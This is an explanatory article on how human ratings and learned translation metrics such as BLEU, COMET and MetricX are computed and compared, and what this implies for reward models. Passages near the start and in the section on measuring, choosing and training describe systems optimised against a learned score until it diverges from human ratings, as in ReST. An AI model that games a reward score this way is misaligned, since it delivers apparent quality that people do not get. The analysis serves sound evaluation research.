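# Why learned translation metrics disagree with human judgements, and what that implies for reward models

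## How people and programs judge a translation

A learned translation metric is a neural network that predicts the score a person would give a translation. In an experiment known as ReST, a translation system was trained to raise such a score, and the score kept rising after the system's human ratings had stopped improving. This matters outside translation because developers train large language models using reward models, which produce similar learned scores. Translation has an unusually long record of both kinds of judgement, since people and programs have scored the same translations for most of the past twenty years.

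Suppose a German shop notice, the *source*, reads "Montags öffnet die Bäckerei erst um neun, weil der Ofen gewartet wird". A human translator writes the *reference*, a version kept for comparison: "On Mondays the bakery doesn't open until nine, because the oven is being serviced". A translation *system*, which may be a specialised program, a general language model or an online service, produces "On mondays the bakery opens at nine because the oven is waiting". (The German verb "warten" means both to wait and to service a machine.) A *segment* is the stretch of text that people or programs score as one unit, here a single sentence.

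A *metric* is a program that scores the quality of the system's sentence without a human judge. Many metrics compare the sentence with the reference. A *reference-free metric*, also called quality estimation (QE), uses only the source and the translation. A *learned metric* scores translations with a neural network trained on human ratings; well-known examples are BLEURT, COMET and MetricX.

### The Conference on Machine Translation

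Most of the evidence on metrics and raters comes from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each year the organisers publish new source texts, teams submit their systems' translations, and people rate them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers collected from language models and online translation services. Professional annotators rated the output in half of the 30 language pairs.

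In a companion task, metric developers score the same translations, and the organisers compare these scores with the human ones. WMT (2026) placed reference-based and reference-free metrics in one contest, with the human ratings as the "gold standard" for both. Each of a large set of segments therefore has a human score and a collection of metric scores, both of which are needed to find where a metric and the raters disagree. The organisers release the ratings for others to reuse.

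WMT's references are less authoritative than their name suggests. In 2025 the human reference was in the top group of translations for only six of 15 language pairs. In 2026 the organisers gave metric developers references for only some language pairs, and those were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. Segments have also become longer, from mostly single sentences through 2024 to one or more paragraphs, typically around 100 words, in 2025.

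### Four ways of asking people

Human ratings are treated as the gold standard, but WMT has changed how it collects them more than once. At its first two evaluations, raters gave separate marks for adequacy (whether the meaning survived) and fluency (whether the result was good language). From 2008, they ranked outputs against each other. In 2017, Direct Assessment replaced ranking, according to the history in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024).

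In Direct Assessment (DA), the rater reads a translation and gives it one number from 0 to 100. From 2022 WMT used a variant with fuller descriptions of what the points on the scale mean. Translators of any level and other bilingual speakers can do the work, which keeps it cheap. But the number doesn't show what went wrong. Two raters may both give the bakery sentence 70, one because of the oven and the other because of the small m in "mondays". Scores also vary a great deal, so organisers need many of them per system. Raters tend to favour fluency, so a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning can score well. In WMT's 2023 English–German evaluation, DA raters put the human translation in the second group of systems, while error-marking experts put it alone at the top. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the DA raters were reacting to style and fluency, which accounted for 60% of the errors the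 experts marked in that translation.

Those experts were using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which in spite of its name is a procedure for people. A trained specialist marks every error, assigns it a category such as terminology or style, and grades it major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the common version a major error weighs 5 and a minor error 1. The bakery sentence has one major error (the waiting oven) and two minor ones (the lower-case "mondays" and the lost "not until"), so its penalty is

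5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7.

WMT writes this as −7, so that higher is still better.

MQM annotations show a developer what to fix, but they are expensive. Specialists can cost twice as much per hour as DA raters, and a rated segment can cost up to about ten times as much. For some languages there are hardly any specialists to hire. MQM can also penalise the same problem twice. If the bakery notice appears twice in one segment, the penalty doubles to 14, although the translation is no worse, and a single grammatical slip that affects two separate words can count as two errors. Nor can MQM scores separate a merely correct translation from a very good one, because all segments without errors tie. In Kocmi and colleagues' comparison, the WMT specialists found no errors in 30.8% of the segments, while only 5.2% of the DA scores for the same material were a full 100.

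Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise between marking errors and giving an overall score. The rater first highlights each error in the translation as major or minor, without assigning it a category, and uses a special tag for anything missing. With the highlights still visible, the rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100. The result is this score rather than a sum of penalties. The idea is that a rater who has just marked a major error is unlikely to reward the sentence for reading well.

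The raters in the ESA trial were bilingual speakers and translators, who did not need MQM training. They took a median of 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM specialists, and their scores ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings. A new round of MQM ratings by other specialists agreed no better with WMT's. Scores computed from the ESA highlights alone agreed less well than the scores the raters gave, which is some evidence that the raters' final judgement adds information missing from the highlights. The trial covered only English-to-German translation.

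ESA raters can still miss many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA raters had marked, while the WMT raters marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Raters may disagree about what is an error and what is a matter of taste, so 21% is probably not the share of true errors caught. The large gap between the two percentages is harder to explain by such disagreement. A separate set of ESA annotations in the same comparison covered 52% of the translators' errors, so much of the shortfall seems to come from the particular raters and not just the ESA procedure.

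Under the ESA guidelines, raters should score better translations above worse ones, but they see only one translation of each source on the screen. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, cESA, that shows the rater several systems' translations of the same document in parallel columns. The rater marks major and minor errors in each translation and scores each segment from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. Each band of the scale has a description. A score of 85 or above means the text needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or below means it has to be translated again from scratch. With the columns side by side, a rater who reads "the oven is being serviced" in one is unlikely to miss the error if the next says "the oven is waiting".

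Zouhar and colleagues tested this with professional translators on English–Japanese output from WMT 2025. Showing three translations on the screen instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Adding a fourth translation brought no further gain. Some of the improvement over ordinary ESA comes from the clearer guidelines and the stepped scale, which in a smaller trial narrowed the gap between raters from 15.9 points to 13.4 with just one translation on the screen.

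Raters working this way judge each translation partly against the others on the screen. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a system's score by about half a point on average. Zouhar and colleagues consider this negligible, and random placement spreads the effect over all systems, but the best two systems in their three-column data were only 0.6 points apart. The layout also raised the human translation from fifth of ten when raters saw one output at a time to third when they saw three. When every column contains the same error, raters have no better version on the screen to help them notice it.

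WMT adopted cESA in 2026. Raters see three outputs at once, with the surrounding document visible, and the metrics competing in WMT's score-prediction task have to predict the cESA score (WMT, 2026).

### The same job done by a program

Written as a function, a learned metric is

score = f(source, translation, reference),

with the reference left out in the reference-free case. The function f is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To fit it, developers take translations that people have already rated and adjust the parameters until the network's scores come close to the human ones, for instance by making the sum of squared differences

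Σ (f(sourceᵢ, translationᵢ, referenceᵢ) − human scoreᵢ)²

as small as possible. The human scores come largely from WMT. The training data on offer to metric developers in 2026 consists of rankings from 2008 to 2015, DA scores from 2016 to 2024, MQM annotations from 2020 to 2024 and ESA annotations from 2025. A network fitted to all of it is an average over procedures that do not measure quite the same thing, and the cESA scores it then has to predict come from yet another.

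A *reward model* is a learned scorer of outputs whose score developers use to train or steer another model. The model in training, which produces the outputs and changes so as to earn more reward, is the *policy*. For a chatbot the scorer has the form

reward = g(prompt, response),

where g is again a neural network fitted to human judgements. Put the source in place of the prompt and the translation in place of the response, and this is a reference-free metric. Nothing in the mathematics separates the two. A developer who trains a translation system on a metric's score has turned the metric into a reward model by using it as one.

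Developers of translation metrics have mostly had scores for single translations, whereas people who build reward models often collect choices between two responses and train the model to score the chosen one higher. But a metric can also be trained on comparisons. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a reference-free metric on the differences between human judgements of two translations. Given a source and two candidates, their network predicts which is better and by how much, and a term in the training objective encourages the prediction to change sign when the candidates are swapped.

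Metrics and reward models also both depend on their raters. If those raters tended to overlook errors such as waiting ovens, a function fitted to their scores is unlikely to penalise them.

### Measuring, choosing, training

How far people can trust a score depends on how they use it. The least risky use is to measure existing translations that were produced without regard to the metric. Some of the metric's error is noise, which averages out over many segments. The rest is bias, which consistently favours the same kind of output and does not average out. A metric with a modest bias can still rank systems roughly correctly if the bias affects them all about equally.

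A metric's errors matter more when a system generates many candidate translations of one source and keeps the one with the best score, because even random errors then affect the result. Suppose that ten candidates are equally good and that the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner's score will exceed its true quality by about 7.7 points on average, or about 12.5 with a hundred candidates. The winner is no better than the others and was chosen only because it had the largest error in its favour. Bias makes matters worse, because selection repeatedly favours translations with features that the metric overrates.

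Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the systems they rated highest. For 2026, the WMT organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking and to stop relying on automatic scores when dropping weak systems before the human evaluation (WMT, 2026).

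Training tends to exploit a metric's flaws more than choosing among candidates does, because it changes the candidates. The developer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, generates new ones, scores them and repeats. If a metric gives a few extra points for some turn of phrase, choosing can exploit the flaw only where a candidate already contains the phrase, while training can spread the phrase through everything the policy writes. The outputs may also become unlike the translations that people rated when developers fitted the metric, so that no human scores constrain the metric's judgement of them. Still, keeping the best of ten thousand candidates may well exploit a metric's flaws more than a few cautious steps of training.

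## From BLEU to BLEURT, COMET and MetricX: how the scores are computed

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed scoring a translation by how closely its wording matches one or more professional references. A program could do this quickly and cheaply by counting shared words and phrases, whereas a human evaluation could take months. BLEU was the standard metric for nearly two decades, and it did not use human ratings. The learned metrics that followed replaced the counting rule with a neural network trained on such ratings. They differ in the texts the network takes as input and the ratings it is trained on. All of them also score kinds of output that no rater has judged.

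### BLEU and shared words

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, the program computes a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the output).

BLEU counts a word or phrase as a match no more times than it appears in the reference, a limit Papineni and colleagues call clipping. Without it, the output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect one-word precision against the reference "The cat is on the mat". The reference contains "the" twice, so BLEU counts only two of the seven words as matches, and p₁ is 2/7.

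Precision by itself favours short outputs, because a system could offer the two words it is sure of and stop. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by this penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

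It runs from 0 to 1, though many people print it multiplied by 100.

A shorter bakery notice has the reference "the bakery is not open on Mondays before nine". One system loses the negation and produces "the bakery is open on Mondays before nine". Another produces a correct paraphrase, "on Mondays before nine the bakery is closed". Both outputs have eight words and the reference has nine, so both get a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 9/8), or about 0.88.

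| | Negation lost | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 8/8 | 7/8 |
| Pairs (p₂) | 6/7 | 5/7 |
| Triples (p₃) | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| Runs of four (p₄) | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The translation that drops "not" scores much higher than the paraphrase, even though it would send customers to the bakery when it is closed. Dropping "not" affects only the n-grams that span the gap, while the paraphrase loses matches at the word "closed" and where the two halves of the sentence are swapped. A freer version, "the bakery opens at nine on Mondays", shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its p₃ is zero and its score is therefore zero too.

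Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could misjudge single sentences, but they claimed it needs to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set. If every reference has "economy of East Asia", a system loses matches for the equally good "East Asian economy", but all systems run the same risk, so the losses cancel in a comparison. They expected BLEU's errors to be either noise or a bias that all systems share. Their own test supported this, because BLEU ranked three commercial systems and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did. The score itself meant little because it depended on the number of references. One of the translators scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

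*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) disputed that the errors cancel. One of its arguments is that BLEU ignores where in a sentence an n-gram occurs, so anyone can cut an output wherever a pair of neighbouring words doesn't match a reference and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. An 18-token output with ten matching pairs falls into eight pieces, which gives 8! = 40,320 orderings with a similar score, almost all of them gibberish.

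Callison-Burch and colleagues also drew evidence from real systems. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth of seven by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems of one type, and their BLEU scores closely tracked the human adequacy scores (R² = 0.87). Including the human-assisted entry cut R² to 0.14. Callison-Burch and colleagues then had three judges rate French-to-English output from Systran, which used hand-written rules, and from two statistical systems. BLEU greatly underrated Systran.

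BLEU's bias depended on how a system worked, so it didn't cancel out when different kinds of system were compared. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones, and advised against using it to compare systems built in different ways. They also accepted it as a target for tuning a system's parameters until a better metric was available. That last position is slightly at odds with their own data, because most of the six statistical entries had been tuned to BLEU, which may partly explain why BLEU overrated them relative to the human-assisted entry.

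Other metrics match less strictly. METEOR, from 2005, also measures how much of the reference the output covers, and it accepts synonyms and shared word stems as matches. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and block moves needed to turn the output into the reference, and divides by the reference's length. It makes the same mistake as BLEU on the bakery notice, because the translation that loses the negation needs one edit and the correct paraphrase needs three. The metric chrF compares sequences of characters, so "servicing" partly matches "serviced". None of these metrics uses the source text, and all of them can treat a missing "not" as a small difference.

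BERTScore and YiSi-1 use a pretrained language model to represent each word in its context as a vector, then measure how similar the output's vectors are to the reference's (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). "Closed" and "not open" can then count as near matches. But people still wrote the rule that combines the similarities, and it uses no human ratings.

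### BLEURT and damaged sentences

BLEURT left the whole comparison to a network. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a language model that had learned to fill gaps in text. They fed it the reference and the output together. BERT turns the pair into a vector v, and one extra layer converts that into a score:

score = W·v + b.

They then adjusted W, b and all of BERT's own parameters to reduce the squared error against WMT's human ratings.

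For the 2017 test, Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 human-rated translations to train BLEURT, a network of several hundred million parameters. Translation systems also keep improving, so a metric has to score translations that are better than most of those it was trained on. The team dealt with both problems by adding a training stage before the one that used human ratings. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies. In some, they blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, which might change "Mondays" to "Sundays" but leave the sentence fluent. They translated others into another language and back, which produces paraphrases and occasional translation errors. They also deleted words at random in roughly 30% of the copies.

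Because no person had rated these sentence pairs, the network learned to predict nine signals that other programs could compute for each pair, including BLEU, BERTScore, the probability that one sentence is a back-translation of the other, and a classifier's prediction of whether the original implies or contradicts the altered copy. The classifier's prediction is the signal most likely to detect a missing "not". When Sellam and colleagues tried the signals separately, this prediction, the back-translation probabilities and BERTScore improved the finished metric, while BLEU made it slightly worse.

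One experiment in the BLEURT paper comes close to the problem of optimising against a metric. It fitted BLEURT mainly to badly rated translations and tested it on well-rated ones, increasing the mismatch in steps. Without the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT soon agreed with raters less than sentence-level BLEU did. With that stage, it did worse than BLEU only at the largest mismatch, where it had 11.9% of the original ratings to learn from. The extra stage helps a metric extrapolate, but the test translations came from ordinary systems. Translations selected for high BLEURT scores would have been a harder test.

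The original BLEURT scores only English output and does not use the source text, so if the reference has a mistake or leaves out a detail, the metric has no other text to check against. It learns to score errors from rated translations and from three kinds of alteration, which Sellam and colleagues had to choose without knowing what future systems would get wrong. None of the alterations closely resembles, for example, a fluent sentence that a system has invented and added.

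### COMET and xCOMET

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, brought the source text into the comparison. Working at the translation company Unbabel, they used XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in many languages, which tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings even across languages. COMET runs the source, the output and the reference through it separately and averages each into a single vector: s for the source, h for the output (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference. It then builds a longer list of numbers,

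x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position and |h−s| is the size of the difference at each position. A small network turns x into a score. Rei and colleagues left out s on its own because adding it made almost no difference.

In principle, this design lets COMET detect that an output departs from the source even when the reference is poor. But the final network never compares the words of the texts directly. It receives the three vectors, each an average over a whole segment, so it can detect a wrong digit or a missing "not" only through a shift in that average.

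Rei and colleagues fitted three versions to three kinds of human judgement. One predicted how much editing a person had needed to correct a translation, using 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences. Another predicted MQM scores for 12,000 customer-support messages. The third learned from pairs of translations of which WMT's raters had scored one higher. Training moved the better translation h⁺ closer to the source than the worse one h⁻, by at least a margin ε, through the loss

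max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε),

with d for the distance between vectors, plus the same term with the reference in place of the source. The comparison version did best in seven of eight language pairs with English as the source.

WMT's convention at the time was to discard a pair of translations if their DA scores were within 25 points of each other, since a small gap between a few ratings could easily be noise. The comparison version of COMET therefore learned only from fairly large differences. Developers choosing between two strong systems mostly face small differences, which the training data did not directly cover.

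COMET-22, the 2022 version, predicts DA scores with a larger encoder, and Unbabel made its output run from 0 to 1 to make it easier to read. A related metric, CometKiwi, works without a reference. It encodes the source and the translation together, and Lavie and colleagues describe fitting it to the same ratings as COMET-22. Because it has no known good translation to compare against, its accuracy depends on how well the encoder handles both languages.

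All these metrics return a number without an explanation. xCOMET, which Guerreiro and colleagues introduced in 2023, also labels the words of the translation. It is trained on WMT's MQM annotations to predict whether each token belongs to an error and how severe that error is. In the first bakery sentence, it might mark "waiting" as major and "mondays" as minor. xCOMET uses severity weights like those of MQM to turn the labels into a quality estimate, which it combines with a directly predicted score. The labels show users where the predicted errors are, but they can't mark words that are missing from the translation.

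A language model can also write out the errors as text. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained Google's open model Gemma 3 to list each error with its severity and category. If the model lists "the" as an error and the segment contains that word several times, the error's location is unclear. In one set of English–German annotations, 21% of the marked errors were text that appeared more than once in the segment. Juraska and colleagues trained the model to quote the neighbouring words in such cases.

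### MetricX from 2022 to 2025

Google's MetricX benefited a good deal from using a large model. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked the 2022 version, MetricX XXL, first. That version used mT5-XXL, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters, while the encoder in the first COMET has fewer than 0.3 billion.

*MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) joins the translation and the reference into one text, with a label in front of each, so the network can compare them word by word. The network, mT5, is built to generate text, so at its first output step it assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary. It is trained so that the number for one otherwise unused token is the quality score. The reference-based version does not receive the source text, which replaces the reference in the reference-free version.

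The developers fitted the network in two stages. The first used DA scores from 2015 to 2020. These came from hundreds of people, some strict and some lenient, so the developers used versions that WMT had put on a common footing:

z = (rating − that rater's average) / that rater's standard deviation.

A few of these values were as low as −17, and a squared-error loss would have given them far too much weight, so Juraska and colleagues clipped all values to between −1 and 1. Rescaling and clipping improved agreement with raters on individual segments but somewhat reduced agreement on the ranking of systems.

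The second stage used MQM scores, but only about 114,000 of them, for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. The network had no expert error annotations for a language such as Czech, so any ability to score Czech translations as an MQM specialist would has to carry over from other languages.

The MetricX scale also comes from MQM. In the 2022 English–German and Chinese–English ratings, specialists marked at most five errors per segment and gave a penalty of 25 to any segment too garbled to annotate, so penalties ran from 0 to 25. Juraska and colleagues reversed the sign, so −25 is the worst possible score and 0 the best. MetricX-24 instead outputs positive scores, and lower ones are better.

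When trained only on human ratings, MetricX did not reliably score an exact copy of the reference above a machine translation, so its developers had to add artificial examples to teach it to do so. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to failures that are rare in WMT's data, including translations that omit or repeat material, lack their final punctuation, or read fluently but are unrelated to the source. Many of these examples are labelled with the worst score, 25. They make the metric less vulnerable to the failures its developers thought of, but not necessarily to others.

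The 2024 version of MetricX was also the first hybrid, a single network trained on translations paired with the source, the reference or both, so users can supply whichever they have. For the 2025 version, Juraska and colleagues dropped the reference-only examples from the second stage of training. The MQM specialists had scored translations from the source without seeing a reference, so pairing their scores with only a reference might mislead the network.

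MetricX-25 replaced mT5 with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Its developers removed the part that generates text and kept the part that turns text into vectors. A final layer computes the score from the average of these vectors. The input contains the names of the two languages, including the dialect where that matters, then the texts, and on the last line the type of score to predict, MQM or ESA. The developers also removed the limit of 25 on penalties, because a paragraph-long segment with eight major errors has a penalty of 40.

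Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25's "ESA" setting on DA scores, which use the same 0 to 100 scale as ESA ratings and have a similar distribution. Only one year of ESA ratings existed when they built the metric, and they reserved it for checking their models. MetricX-25 may well have learned the DA raters' preference for fluency along with their scale.

### Language models as judges

GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, prompts a general language model to score a translation, without fitting it to human ratings. The prompt contains the source, the translation and, if there is one, a reference. A later version prompts the model to list errors in the style of MQM, and a program computes the score from that list. GEMBA-v2, the 2025 entry, used GPT-4.1 mini without a reference.

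By 2025 the approach had several variants. The WMT organisers gave 12 language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3, the same ESA-like prompt with no worked examples. One team had Gemma 3 give seven marks from 0 to 10 for aspects such as accuracy and fluency before an overall score out of 100. Another entry, TASER, used o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. A team from the University of Amsterdam used the average probability that its model assigned to the words of a translation instead of asking for a score, after training the model so that this probability would reflect quality. The same model was also an entrant in WMT's translation contest, so its own translations were among those it scored.

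Prompted judges can still depend on human ratings, because developers use ratings to choose the prompt. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a reference-free judge built for WMT's 2026 task. They tried six broad prompting strategies on translations with human ESA ratings from 2023 and 2025. They kept the prompts that best separated error-free segments from the others, preferring the cheapest when results were about equal. With the chosen prompt, GPT-5.4 gives a score without reasoning or listing errors. To save money, the program sends up to 20 segments at a time. Scoring the whole 2026 test set took about 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

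No ratings existed for one of the 2026 languages, Northern Sámi, which neither Garland nor Berger speaks. They made their own test by adding random punctuation errors, omissions and stray words to 1,000 segments. BLEURT's developers had altered Wikipedia text in much the same way. Garland and Berger acknowledge that their test falls far short of a real set of rated translations.

A prompted judge can draw on everything its language model learned in training, which is far more than WMT's ratings contain. However, its scores are only loosely tied to any particular human scale. The prompt can describe what 85 out of 100 should mean, but no fitting step corrects a model that consistently scores too high. Garland and Berger had no cESA ratings, so they looked for a prompt whose judgements would stay fairly accurate if the threshold between error-free and faulty segments moved slightly.

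### From "Stop Using BLEU" to late 2026

Freitag and colleagues, who organised the WMT evaluation, subtitled their 2022 report "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". They had compared metrics with specialists' MQM ratings across 201 combinations of language, domain and method of comparison. BLEU came last of 13 reference-based metrics, while MetricX XXL and COMET-22 ranked highest overall. For the first time since 2008, no one had submitted a new metric based purely on matching strings.

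The verdict has held up less well than expected. In 2025, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore beat both the metrics fitted to human ratings and the prompted judges at scoring individual segments that had a reference translation. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising. They list longer and harder source texts, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages as possible factors, but don't claim to have explained it. BLEU still has the flaws shown in the bakery example, but the 2025 result suggests that a network fitted to human ratings can lose its advantage when the texts change.

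The 2025 contest included four kinds of metric: string matching, similarity between word vectors, networks fitted to ratings, and prompted judges. All four remain in use in late 2026. Garland and Berger, for example, compared their GPT-5.4 judge with CometKiwi and xCOMET. Most teams now enter metrics that need no reference translation, which suits developers who want to score machine translations of text that no person has translated.

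Recent designs also vary the scorer's input. One COMET variant from 2025 also takes in two other systems' translations of the same source, much as a cESA rater can look at neighbouring columns. SEGALE-QE, built on MetricX, first splits a long text into sentences and pairs each with its counterpart in the source. A sentence without a counterpart gets the full penalty of 25. This rule is written by hand, like those in BLEU, and covers a failure that the fitted network might miss.

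## What it means for a metric to agree with raters

A metric can rank translation systems in the same order as raters do and still rank most individual translations in the wrong order. The table below shows this with invented scores out of 100 for four systems that translated the same three segments. Each cell gives the human score, then the metric's score.

| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
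|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 96 | 85 / 72 | 80 / 75 | 85 / 81 |
| B | 80 / 84 | 80 / 75 | 74 / 72 | 78 / 77 |
| C | 70 / 66 | 75 / 78 | 71 / 78 | 72 / 74 |
| D | 40 / 30 | 70 / 80 | 70 / 79 | 60 / 63 |

The raters and the metric both rank the systems A, B, C, D by average score, and the raters also prefer them in that order on every segment. The metric matches the raters on segment 1, reverses their order completely on segment 2, and orders only the pair A and B correctly on segment 3. Each segment has six pairs of translations, so the metric orders 7 of the 18 pairs correctly. Its averages still give the raters' ranking because the large, correct differences on segment 1 outweigh the small, wrong ones on the other two.

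A developer who uses this metric to choose a system will choose A, whose translations have an average human score of 85. If the developer instead uses it to choose the best of the four translations for each segment, they will get A's version of the first and D's version of the other two. These three translations have an average human score of 76.7, not much better than the 73.8 expected from choosing at random.

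Real metrics are seldom this wrong, but averaging helps them too. Suppose that one system's translation is better than another's by a quarter of a point on every segment, and that the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single segment, the metric scores the better translation higher only 57% of the time. Averaging over 200 segments raises this to about 99%, but would not remove a bias towards one system's style.

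### Agreement on systems

The oldest of the common measures is Pearson correlation. With h for a system's average human score, m for its average metric score, and h̄ and m̄ for the means over all systems,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²).

Pearson correlation is 1 if the systems lie on a rising straight line when one score is plotted against the other, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if the line falls. It depends on how well the metric matches the relative sizes of the gaps between systems, as well as their order. The averages in the table have a correlation of 0.99.

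Pairwise accuracy uses only the order of the systems. It is the share of system pairs in which the metric and the raters rank the same system higher, which is six out of six in the table. WMT used it from 2021 to 2023. Its weakness is that it counts every pair equally. If two systems' human scores differ by a tenth of a point, their order may be due to chance, yet that pair affects the metric's accuracy as much as one where the raters saw an obvious difference.

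Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes this uncertainty into account. For each pair of systems, a program resamples the segment scores to estimate a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a large advantage for one system if the two were equally good. It does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and then computes

SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|).

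Suppose the p-values are 0.45 for the raters and 0.55 for the metric. Raters and metric lean in opposite directions, but neither set of scores is real evidence of a difference. Pairwise accuracy gives the metric 0 for this pair, while SPA gives it 0.9. If the p-values are instead 0.01 and 0.45, both lean the same way, so pairwise accuracy gives the metric 1. SPA gives it only 0.56, because the metric's scores give almost no evidence of a difference that is clear in the human ratings.

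The change from pairwise accuracy to SPA made little difference to the results in 2025. When Lavie and colleagues computed both measures, no metric's two figures differed by more than 0.033. The advantage of SPA was that it distinguished more finely between metrics, separating them into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

### Agreement on single translations

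For individual translations, a common measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The invented metric has a tau of (7 − 11)/18, or −0.22. When there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.2 means the metric gets 60% of pairs right.

Ties complicate this. In the version of tau given here, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. A metric that scores two flawless translations equally gets no credit, even if the raters also scored them equally. This matters a great deal with MQM, where all translations without marked errors tie. In 2023 Deutsch and colleagues proposed an accuracy measure that counts correct ties:

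accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both sets of scores) / all pairs.

A metric like COMET would still be at a disadvantage, because it almost never gives two translations exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a small threshold, and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This helps a metric whose scores are too fine-grained. It can't help a prompted judge that gives 85 to half of the translations, because a threshold can't separate translations that have the same score.

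WMT applies this accuracy only to translations of the same source. Some texts are much harder to translate than others, and when scores are compared across sources, a metric can get credit for recognising the hard ones. Suppose average quality varies between sources with a standard deviation of 1, while translations of a given source vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.25. A program that predicted each source's average quality perfectly, without reading the translations, would have a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores over the whole collection, but it would be useless for choosing between two translations of the same source.

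WMT includes SENTINEL-SRC as a control. It reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of that source the same score. In 2025 its segment-level accuracy was 0.193, because it could be right only where raters had scored two translations equally. Its system-level soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was 0.509, so an SPA of about 0.5 is no evidence that a metric can judge translations.

All these measures concern comparisons, but a publisher may want to know whether a single translation is good enough to print without a check. For 2026, WMT added a task in which programs label each segment as error-free or not, and it measures success with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If 90 of 100 segments are error-free, a program that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its coefficient is treated as 0 because it doesn't separate the two groups. Entrants that submit scores must also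 choose a cut-off, and a metric that ranks translations well can still fail this test if its scores are generally too high.

### Outliers and similar candidates

A single very bad system can inflate Pearson correlation, a problem that Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined in 2020. Suppose four good systems have human scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric scores them 83, 82, 81 and 80. These are the human scores in reverse order, so the correlation is −1. Adding a terrible system with a human score of 30 and a metric score of 40 raises the correlation to 0.99, even though the metric still reverses the order of the four systems that anyone would consider using.

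Pairwise accuracy shows the problem in this case, because the metric gets only four of the ten pairs right. But enough bad systems can inflate pairwise accuracy too. Suppose a metric orders ten good systems at random and five much worse ones at random, but always scores the good ones above the bad ones. On average, it will get 74% of all pairs right. An outlier can also lower a correlation if the metric scores it wrongly, as BLEU did with the human-assisted Arabic–English entry in 2005.

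The opposite problem arises when the candidates are very similar. Suppose that

metric score = quality + error,

where the error is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between score and quality is

r = σ / √(σ² + 1).

When σ is 1, the correlation is 0.71. When σ is 0.25, it falls to 0.24, although the metric's errors are just as large. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 75% to 58%. Agreement therefore depends on both the metric and the set of translations, and high agreement on a mixture of good and bad translations is weak evidence that the metric can rank eight good ones.

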